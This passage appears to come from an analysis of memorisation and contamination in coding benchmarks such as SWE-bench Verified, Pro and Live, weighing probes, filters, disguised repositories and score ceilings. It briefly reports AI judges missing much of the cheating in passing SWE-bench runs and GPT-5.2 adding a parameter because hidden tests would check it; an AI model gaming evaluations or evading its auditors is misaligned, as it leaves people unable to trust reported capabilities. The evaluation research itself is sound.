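**Gemini 3 Flash and django-11099.** This is the strongest of the three cases. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task ID and asked for the description and the patch. Gemini replied that Django's username check allows a line break at the end of a name, and produced the gold patch with the right file, the new regular expression and the exact line numbers. It got the issue's title slightly wrong, but nothing in the question could have led it to the topic. The number in a task ID is the original pull request's number, so Gemini could have learned which issue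 it refers to from GitHub or from a copy of the benchmark.

**GPT-5.2 and django-11451.** The question gave the ID and, as a hint, part of the issue's title, which is about not querying the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the two new lines, which end the login attempt if either the username or the password is missing, although the hint hadn't mentioned passwords.

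OpenAI describes the reply as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines in a different place. Some projects identify users by another field, such as an email address. The developers' version checks that field before treating the username as missing, while GPT-5.2's version stops before checking it, so it would refuse some valid logins. GPT-5.2's reply called the patch approximate. The model evidently remembered the new lines, which have been in Django's code since the merge, but it didn't remember the whole patch correctly.

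**Claude Opus 4.5 and astropy-13236.** The issue asks Astropy to stop converting a certain kind of table data automatically. GPT-5 described this to Claude and asked for the relevant code and the comment above it. Claude quoted both word for word and named the file and function.

The lines Claude quoted from memory are the ones that the gold patch deletes. Every agent can read them in the old code during a normal attempt, and the question had already revealed that the fix stopped the conversion. Claude's answer therefore mainly shows that it had memorised Astropy's source code.

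OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. The examples support this for Gemini and GPT-5.2, and much less clearly for Claude. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced a strong result for any model, so its study can't show how common memorisation is. It also doesn't report running the test on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often the judges produce false positives.

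SWE-bench Pro is the closest thing to a control. OpenAI used the same procedure on it and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. Pro's tasks may well have leaked less, but its gold patches are also about three times as long as those in the original SWE-bench. A model would be less likely to recite a longer patch even if it had seen both benchmarks equally often.

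*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often some newer and mostly smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, remember benchmark tasks. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, starting with the ID and the vaguest information. After each piece, they checked the model's reply against the hidden solution for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of tasks, and part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

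The 65% includes replies that only named the right file or function, which models can often infer, so it isn't much stronger evidence of memorisation than o3's 76%. The 18% is more meaningful, but the experts didn't try the procedure on new tasks either, and a model that has read half of an issue can sometimes guess a one-line fix.

### Whether agents use what they remember

All of these tests show what a model can produce when asked. In a benchmark run, the agent is not asked to recall anything and can read the code, so it may solve the task by reasoning even if it could have recited the answer.

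Anthropic describes such a case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The transcript of one SWE-bench task showed that the model first worked out, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the developers' version. The patch it submitted looks copied because it contains the same helper functions as the gold patch, but the model might have passed without the memory.

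Similarity between patches is therefore a poor guide to memorisation. It can also miss cases because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model that remembers the idea behind a fix may express it in different code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the assumption that a memorised answer will come out the same each time while reasoning will lead to varied solutions. That may work for long patches, but not for simple bugs with one natural fix.

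Remembered code also doesn't guarantee a pass. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models rebuild 186 public programs from a specification, and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 programs. Matches this long are hard to explain without memory, but a large overlap was far from ensuring that a program passed its tests.

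A better way to test whether agents rely on memory is to make the repository unfamiliar and see how their results change. Chen and colleagues did this by renaming a project's files, functions and classes throughout, so that Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issue, reordered the functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The agent worked in this altered version, and a program translated its patch back for grading.

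On one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, although it submitted the same patch both times. With the real names, it went almost straight to the right file. Its memory of the project saved a great deal of searching but did not supply the answer.

Across all 500 Verified tasks, the full disguise lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. Renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewriting the code near the bug by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2.0 points and didn't lower the other two. If the agents had mainly recognised the issue's wording and recalled the matching patch, rewording should have lowered their scores more. The results fit familiarity with the project better, but they don't rule out memory of the task, because renaming would also interfere with a remembered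 patch.

A simpler explanation is that the renamed code might be harder to follow, even for a programmer who had never seen Django, because "QuerySet" describes a set of database queries and "LedgerSuite" doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the test is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified. It had only 19 passes on the new tasks, so a similar loss there would have been four or five tasks, which random variation between runs could hide.

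### Passes that depend on unstated details

Memorisation is easiest to recognise when a task can't reasonably be solved without it. Some Verified tests require names or behaviour that the task description doesn't mention, so passing them suggests that the model got the missing details elsewhere. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

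One of them was django-14725, the task with the unmentioned parameter "edit_only". GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had added the parameter, noticed that it was working on a development copy of version 4.1, and inferred that the copy might be older than the parameter. It then decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

This transcript shows the model using its memory during a real attempt, which none of the question-and-answer tests can show. The model remembered the later version of Django, as the release notes describe it. It didn't recite the gold patch or mention the benchmark task. OpenAI published the reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 30 passes came about the same way.

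High scores on Verified raise the same question on a larger scale. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, and described these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If they really were impossible, no model could pass more than 418 tasks, or 83.6%. Anthropic reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs, which is 469.5 tasks per run. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 51.5 of the 82 faulty ones on average:

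469.5 − 418 = 51.5, and 51.5 / 82 = 63%

If it passed 97% of the sound tasks instead of all of them, it must have passed 64 of the faulty ones, or 78%. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored higher, at 95.5% (R&D World, 2026), so it must have passed at least 59.5 of the faulty tasks.

Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 have narrow tests. Even if Mythos Preview passed all of the other 33, it must have passed about 19 of the 49 in an average run.

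A model could get such passes from memory, and the "edit_only" case proves that this sometimes happens. It could also find the fix in the project's history.

A model could also pass by guessing well. The tests for one pylint task import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't name. The same test file also imports get_visibility, and a model that imitates the names around it might well choose get_annotation, as OpenAI concedes some models might. A thorough model can also pass tests that cover more than the description. For example, fixing everything wrong with SymPy's nthroot_mod function would satisfy the tests for the two issues that the description leaves out. Guessing is less likely to succeed when a test requires an arbitrary result, such as the text "0-0-0" for an invalid date in Django.

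The third explanation is that some of the 82 tasks were never impossible. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro also suggests that reviewers can be too pessimistic, since the agents that could explore the repository found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

So 83.6% was never a true ceiling, and a score above it isn't enough to show that a model memorised the answers. Anthropic argues that memorisation isn't the main reason for the improvement, because the model kept most of its lead over older models after Anthropic filtered out memorised patches. Memorisation could still explain many of the passes on the 82 faulty tasks, since the older models may have remembered some of the same details.

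Mythos Preview's 63% is hard to interpret without knowing how often models pass equally underspecified tasks that are newer than their training data. If models guessed the developers' unstated choices on 60% of those tasks, memory would not be needed to explain the 63%. If they did so on only 10%, memory or copying would be almost the only explanation left.

The same arithmetic needs more care for SWE-bench Pro, where the best score is 80.3% although OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks broken. All 82 faults in Verified make a task harder to pass. In Pro, some of the broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete fixes and so make passing easier. Those tasks don't lower the ceiling, and leaving them out of the calculation shrinks the apparent excess:

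| Reviewers of Pro's 731 tasks | Broken tasks | With low-coverage tests | Remaining broken tasks | Ceiling if none of these can be passed | Passes above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 30 | 170 | 561 (76.7%) | 26 |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 69 | 180 | 551 (75.4%) | 36 |

The correction reduces the excess from the 56 or 105 passes calculated earlier, so the leading model needs to have passed only 15–20% of the broken tasks that are hard to pass, compared with at least 63% for Mythos Preview on Verified. The correction is approximate, because a task can have both a test that is too lenient and another that is too strict. But a model could plausibly reach 15–20% just by guessing well, so Pro's top score is much weaker evidence of memorisation than Verified's.

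## Measuring how far memorisation raises scores

A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, so the gain from memorisation is the difference between the model's score and the score it would have got if it had never seen the tasks. Measuring that second score would require training the model again on different data, so researchers estimate it by removing suspect tasks, using tasks the model can't have seen, or disguising the original tasks.

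In an early attempt, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that are older than SWE-bench. Ganhotra reports that they found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' results on the exercises most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may not come from memorisation, because exercises that resemble a lot of public code are probably also common and simple. The newer methods have the same problem, since the tasks a model has seen usually differ from unseen tasks in other ways too.

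### Removing the suspect tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether memorisation explained the model's large lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The company used the following procedure on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual:

1. A Claude model acts as auditor. It compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the model memorised the answer. It looks for identical code where other solutions were possible and for comments with the same distinctive wording. Its instructions tell it to discount similarities that any competent solution would have.
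2. A simple rule separately flags patches whose comments largely match those in the gold patch.
3. Both checks run on every attempt by every model. If either check flags any attempt, the task is dropped for all the models.
4. The company recalculates the scores on the remaining tasks, and repeats this with the auditor's threshold set anywhere from lenient to strict.

At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points:

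| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead, points | Smallest possible lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the model's lead, but its analysis is much less informative about how much memorisation raised the model's score.

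Mythos Preview's own pass rate stayed roughly the same however many tasks the filter removed. This doesn't rule out a large effect from memorisation, because a model with such a high score would keep nearly the same pass rate even if it had passed every removed task from memory. On Verified, it passes 469.5 of the 500 tasks on average, or 93.9%. Suppose the filter removes 75 tasks, and the model passed all of them only because it recalled the answers. Its score on the other 425 would be 394.5/425, or 92.8%, which is only 1.1 points lower. Without memorisation, its score on the full benchmark would have been 394.5/500, or 78.9%.

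The older models' pass rates were lower with the flagged tasks included, so those tasks were harder than average for them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models didn't solve independently. A much stronger model could also produce this pattern without having memorised any tasks.

We can roughly estimate the gain from memorisation by assuming that, without it, Mythos Preview would have led Opus 4.6 by the same margin on the flagged tasks as on the rest. The gain then equals the narrowing of the lead, which is at most 3.5 points. This estimate leaves out memorised tasks that the auditor missed and any gain that both models share, since a shared gain doesn't change the lead.

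Dropping tasks flagged for any model can slightly widen Mythos Preview's lead over another model, although Anthropic describes the practice as conservative, meaning that it works against Mythos Preview. When both models pass a flagged task, removing it doesn't change the difference in the number of tasks they pass, but that difference becomes a larger share of a smaller benchmark.

### Whether an imperfect detector could hide the gain

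In *anthropic-error*, the critic kmdupr33 uses a short program to argue that a lead due entirely to memory could survive this kind of filter. The program simulates 500 tasks, of which "Opus" passes 80%. "Mythos" has the same ability but also remembers the answers to half the tasks that Opus fails, so it passes 90%. Each task gets a random memorisation score, which is higher for the remembered tasks, though often not high enough to stand out. The program removes the suspect tasks at each threshold and plots both pass rates. Mythos leads by about nine or ten points at every threshold.

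However, unlike Anthropic, the program removes a task only from the results of the model whose own memorisation score is too high. This can leave one model ahead because of memorisation even when the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose Opus passes 80 of 100 tasks, and Mythos passes the same 80 plus ten that it has memorised. The detector removes those ten from Mythos's results, leaving 80 passes out of 90 (88.9%), while Opus still has 80 out of 100, so Mythos leads by 8.9 points. If the ten tasks are dropped for both models, both have 80 out of 90 and the lead disappears.

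The simulation's assumptions can also be combined with Anthropic's rule. The expected leads are then:

| Tasks kept for Mythos | Lead when each model is filtered separately | Lead when tasks are dropped for both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 84% | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 49% | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 27% | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

If memorisation explained the whole lead and the real auditor were as good as the simulated one, the lead should have fallen by nearly half at a moderate threshold and almost vanished at a strict one. But Anthropic reports a substantial lead at every threshold.

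A worse auditor could still hide the gain, and the company doesn't report how often its auditor misses a memorised patch. But we can calculate the lowest miss rate at which memorisation could explain the whole lead. On Verified, the lead of 13.1 points is 65.5 of the 500 tasks. After the filter removed 75 tasks, the lead was 9.6 points on the other 425, or about 41 tasks, so the filter removed at most 25 tasks from the lead. If the whole lead came from memorisation, the auditor must have missed at least 62% of those 65.5 tasks. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Pro and 54% for Multilingual.

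Miss rates that high are possible, since the AI judges tested in *ImpossibleBench* missed 35–58% of the cheating in passing SWE-bench runs, although their task was different. A patch can also depend on memory without looking like the gold patch. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter name "edit_only", which the tests required, but it could have written the rest of the patch independently.

Anthropic also points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data. This is better evidence against memorisation than the filter, but outsiders can't check it. The company could make the filter more convincing by running the auditor on a model deliberately trained on some of the gold patches, to count misses, and on tasks newer than the training data, to count false alarms.

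### The laboratories' notes on their own scores

Anthropic screened its results again for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released later in April 2026. According to the announcement's footnote, quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the screens flagged some of the SWE-bench problems, and Opus 4.7 kept its margin over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded them. The post objects that Anthropic still published the unfiltered SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3% and did not identify the flagged problems.

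OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compares that 64.3% with 58.6% for GPT-5.5, and marks the benchmark's name with an asterisk. Ganhotra quotes the accompanying note, which warns that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The warning is fair, but readers can't use it to correct either score.

The difference between the two models is 5.7 points, or about 42 of Pro's 731 tasks. Anthropic's filter removed at least 58 Pro tasks in its analysis of Mythos Preview. Memorisation could therefore explain the whole difference, but GPT-5.5 could have gained just as much from it. If both companies also published scores without the flagged tasks, as Ganhotra recommends, and excluded the same tasks, readers could at least compare those scores.

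### The same models on newer and private tasks

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training data ended, or one that was never public. Several benchmarks use tasks with such fixes so that people can compare a model's results on them with its results on older tasks.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system for collecting new tasks from GitHub. The system finds Python issues with merged fixes, uses a language model to work out how to install each project, and runs the tests before and after each fix, as was done for SWE-bench. The researchers, from the cloud company Nebius, run every model five times in the same simple agent. Their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues created before the model's release.

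*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live, which uses a similar approach. Its first version has 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, with issues dating from January 2024 to April 2025. Deng and colleagues made a different kind of comparison with SWE-bench Pro by also running models on its 276 tasks from startups' private code.

| Model | Older or public tasks | Newer or private tasks |
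|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Verified, 39.7% | SWE-rebench, 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Verified, 35.2% | SWE-rebench, 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Verified, 18.1% | SWE-rebench, 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Verified, 11.3% | SWE-rebench, 9.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified, 43.20% | SWE-bench-Live, 19.25% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Pro public, 25.9% | Pro private, 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Pro public, 22.7% | Pro private, 17.8% |
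| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pro public, 17.6% | Pro private, 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Pro public, 13.5% | Pro private, 10.1% |

Every model scored lower on the newer or private tasks. These tasks also seem to be harder, so memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

The clearest case is SWE-bench-Live, whose gold patches change 102.6 lines across 3.3 files on average, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines. A benchmark with larger fixes could easily halve a model's score without any change in what the model has memorised.

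The newer tasks are also less carefully checked. People removed unclear issues and unfair tests from Verified, whereas SWE-rebench uses software to do this. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the human ratings from Verified to judge whether a task's tests were fair, and it agreed with those ratings only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

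Familiarity with SWE-bench's projects doesn't explain much of the drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench-Live. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of the Verified tasks, but only 22.96% of the 216 Live tasks from eight of SWE-bench's projects and 18.89% of the Live tasks from other projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* treats the difference between the two Live scores as support for the idea that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's projects, since those projects are larger and should be harder to work in. That may be right, but the difference is only about four points, with a margin of error of about six.

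Deng and colleagues also report 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on Pro's public tasks, but those runs had different limits, so that score shouldn't be compared with the private one. Doing so would give a fall of more than 33 points instead of 8.5. They attribute the lower private scores to the difficulty of working in companies' codebases. Scale's announcement of the benchmark instead presents the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise to unseen code. Both explanations could be true, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

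Pro's 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison, because they mirror the public ones and come from projects with the same kind of licence. Models may know the code of those projects, but the tasks are unpublished. A clearly lower score on the held-out tasks would therefore suggest that a model had memorised the public ones or been tuned to them, but Deng and colleagues give no results for the held-out tasks.

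DeepSWE goes further by using only tasks written from scratch, whose solutions no project had already merged. The audit figures from Yao and colleagues imply that the attempts they studied passed about 46% of the time on DeepSWE and 51% on Pro. Without the passes that their audit overturned, the rates are 26% and 36%. The gap between the benchmarks nearly doubles with this change in grading, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much memorisation raises scores.

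Newer models also score lower on new tasks. *SWE-rebench February Results*, an article on an AI news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on issues from January and February 2026 and 80.8% on Verified, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.3% and 80.6%. The article treats the wider spread between models on the new tasks as a sign that Verified is contaminated.

The new set is too small to support that. The percentages for five attempts per task are consistent with a set of about 57 tasks, on which a three-point lead is less than two tasks. With five attempts per task, Gemini led Opus by 75.4% to 70.2%. The scores on Verified also came from different agent software, which can change a result by several points.

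### Comparing dates within one benchmark

A fairer test collects every task the same way and compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If memorisation helps much, scores should fall at the cutoff.

SWE-bench-Live allows a rough version of this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could include fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from 2025. Its success rate was fairly steady on tasks from the first quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, apart from a slight dip at the end of 2024. The model doesn't seem to have gained much from fixes being public before its training ended.

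This result may not apply to Verified. Nobody had published the Live tasks as a benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained, so the model could have learned the fixes only from the projects themselves. By contrast, people have been copying SWE-bench's tasks, discussing them and tuning agents on them since 2023.

Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. Of 13 model configurations, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 117 and 105 tasks, so the fall is about five tasks. The two periods are also so close together that both may be later than most of the models' training data.

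*InteractBench* (2026) made a similar comparison using competitive programming problems instead of repository coding tasks, and found no sudden drop in the scores of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But each point on its chart is the average score for all problems from a given year onwards. This smooths out a sudden drop, because the old problems leave the average only a year at a time. Plotting each year's score separately would be a more sensitive test.

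*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published research findings, controls for difficulty more directly by rating each task without looking at the agents' results, then comparing older and newer tasks of the same difficulty. Agents had no consistent advantage on the older tasks. The paper cautions that the groups were small and the training cutoffs approximate, so the result suggests there is no strong effect but doesn't prove it. Coding benchmarks could use the same approach, for example by comparing older and newer fixes of similar length.

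Another way to allow for difficulty is to use a second model that can't have seen the old tasks. Call the possibly contaminated model A and the clean one B:

gain = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

If the new tasks' extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, subtracting the other model's drop from A's leaves the points A gained from having seen the old tasks.

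Such estimates can be unstable, as the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 show. With the March version as A and the December version as B, the estimate from the March and April tasks is (39.7 − 21.3) − (35.2 − 21.9), or 5.1 points. The estimate from the January tasks, on which A and B scored 21.7% and 19.1% respectively, is only 1.9 points. Neither estimate is the full gain from memorisation, because both versions came out after Verified and either could have been trained on it. A clean model B for Verified would be hard to find, since half the issues date from 2020 or earlier and no capable coding agent has training data that ends that early.

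### Disguising the task

Researchers can change how tasks look and compare scores before and after, which avoids comparing different tasks. Chen and colleagues disguised Verified's repositories, which lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. They averaged the results over three disguised versions of each task. When a change affected the code itself, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

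Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks that their memory probes had identified as most strongly leaked. We would expect a larger fall on those tasks if memorisation raises scores, but they didn't run the model on the other 200 for comparison.

These falls don't directly measure how much memorised fixes raised scores, because the researchers limited each attempt to 250 actions and some attempts probably ran out when the agent could still have found the fix. With the disguise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average rose from 46 actions to 100. For the two models that the researchers analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were used to find and examine code, so the agents seem mainly to have lost their knowledge of where things were.

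Chen and colleagues also tried the disguise on 144 questions about three other projects. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed. The questions are about how the code works, and there is no bug fix for a model to remember. A disguise can therefore lower a score even without a memorised patch, either because the model knew the project or because the new names are less helpful.

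The number of actions helps distinguish between those two explanations. With the full disguise, GPT-5.4-mini needed 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on 110 tasks newer than the model. If the new names were just confusing, they should have slowed the agent down about as much on the new tasks. This difference in actions is stronger evidence than the unchanged pass rate on those tasks, which came from only 19 passes. The difference suggests that much of the fall on Verified comes from familiarity, though familiarity with a project is useful expertise as well as a possible source of answers.

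The estimate could also be too low, because a model may recognise a bug despite the disguise. The names of outside libraries and the faulty behaviour described in the issue stay the same.

A stricter test would change the answer as well as the appearance, so that a remembered answer would be wrong. Anthropic did this with 100 questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart could become one about the second-lowest. Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were in the training data, but Mythos Preview and two competing models did better on the altered questions than on the originals. So contamination doesn't necessarily raise a score, although the altered questions may have been slightly easier. For a coding task, researchers could change a requirement and its tests so that the original gold patch fails.

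### Detecting overfitting to the benchmark

A model or agent can be overfitted to a benchmark without remembering any of its answers. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that developers often build and tune agents on parts of SWE-bench. These agents may rely on features that the tasks share, such as a detailed bug report, a Python project and a fix in a single file. New tasks collected in the same way have many of the same features, so a good score on SWE-rebench doesn't rule out this kind of overfitting.

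Rewording tasks can reveal whether an agent has overfitted to their usual format. A programmer should do about equally well if a formal bug report is rewritten as a short message to a colleague with the same facts, but an agent that depends on the usual format will do worse. Using new tasks for this test separates overfitting from memorisation, because the agent has no memorised fix that the rewording could stop it from recalling.

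Chen and colleagues' rewording, which lowered models' scores by at most 2.0 points, is only a mild version of this test. They paraphrased each issue, changed the order of the information and removed incidental details, but each issue was still a full bug report. The small drop suggests that agents don't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't show how they would handle a much shorter request.

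However, shortening a task may remove information that the agent needs to pass the tests. Deng and colleagues removed the lists of requirements and function names from Pro's public tasks, leaving only the problem description. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute this to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know which names and behaviour the tests require. Without that explanation, the drops could easily be mistaken for severe overfitting.
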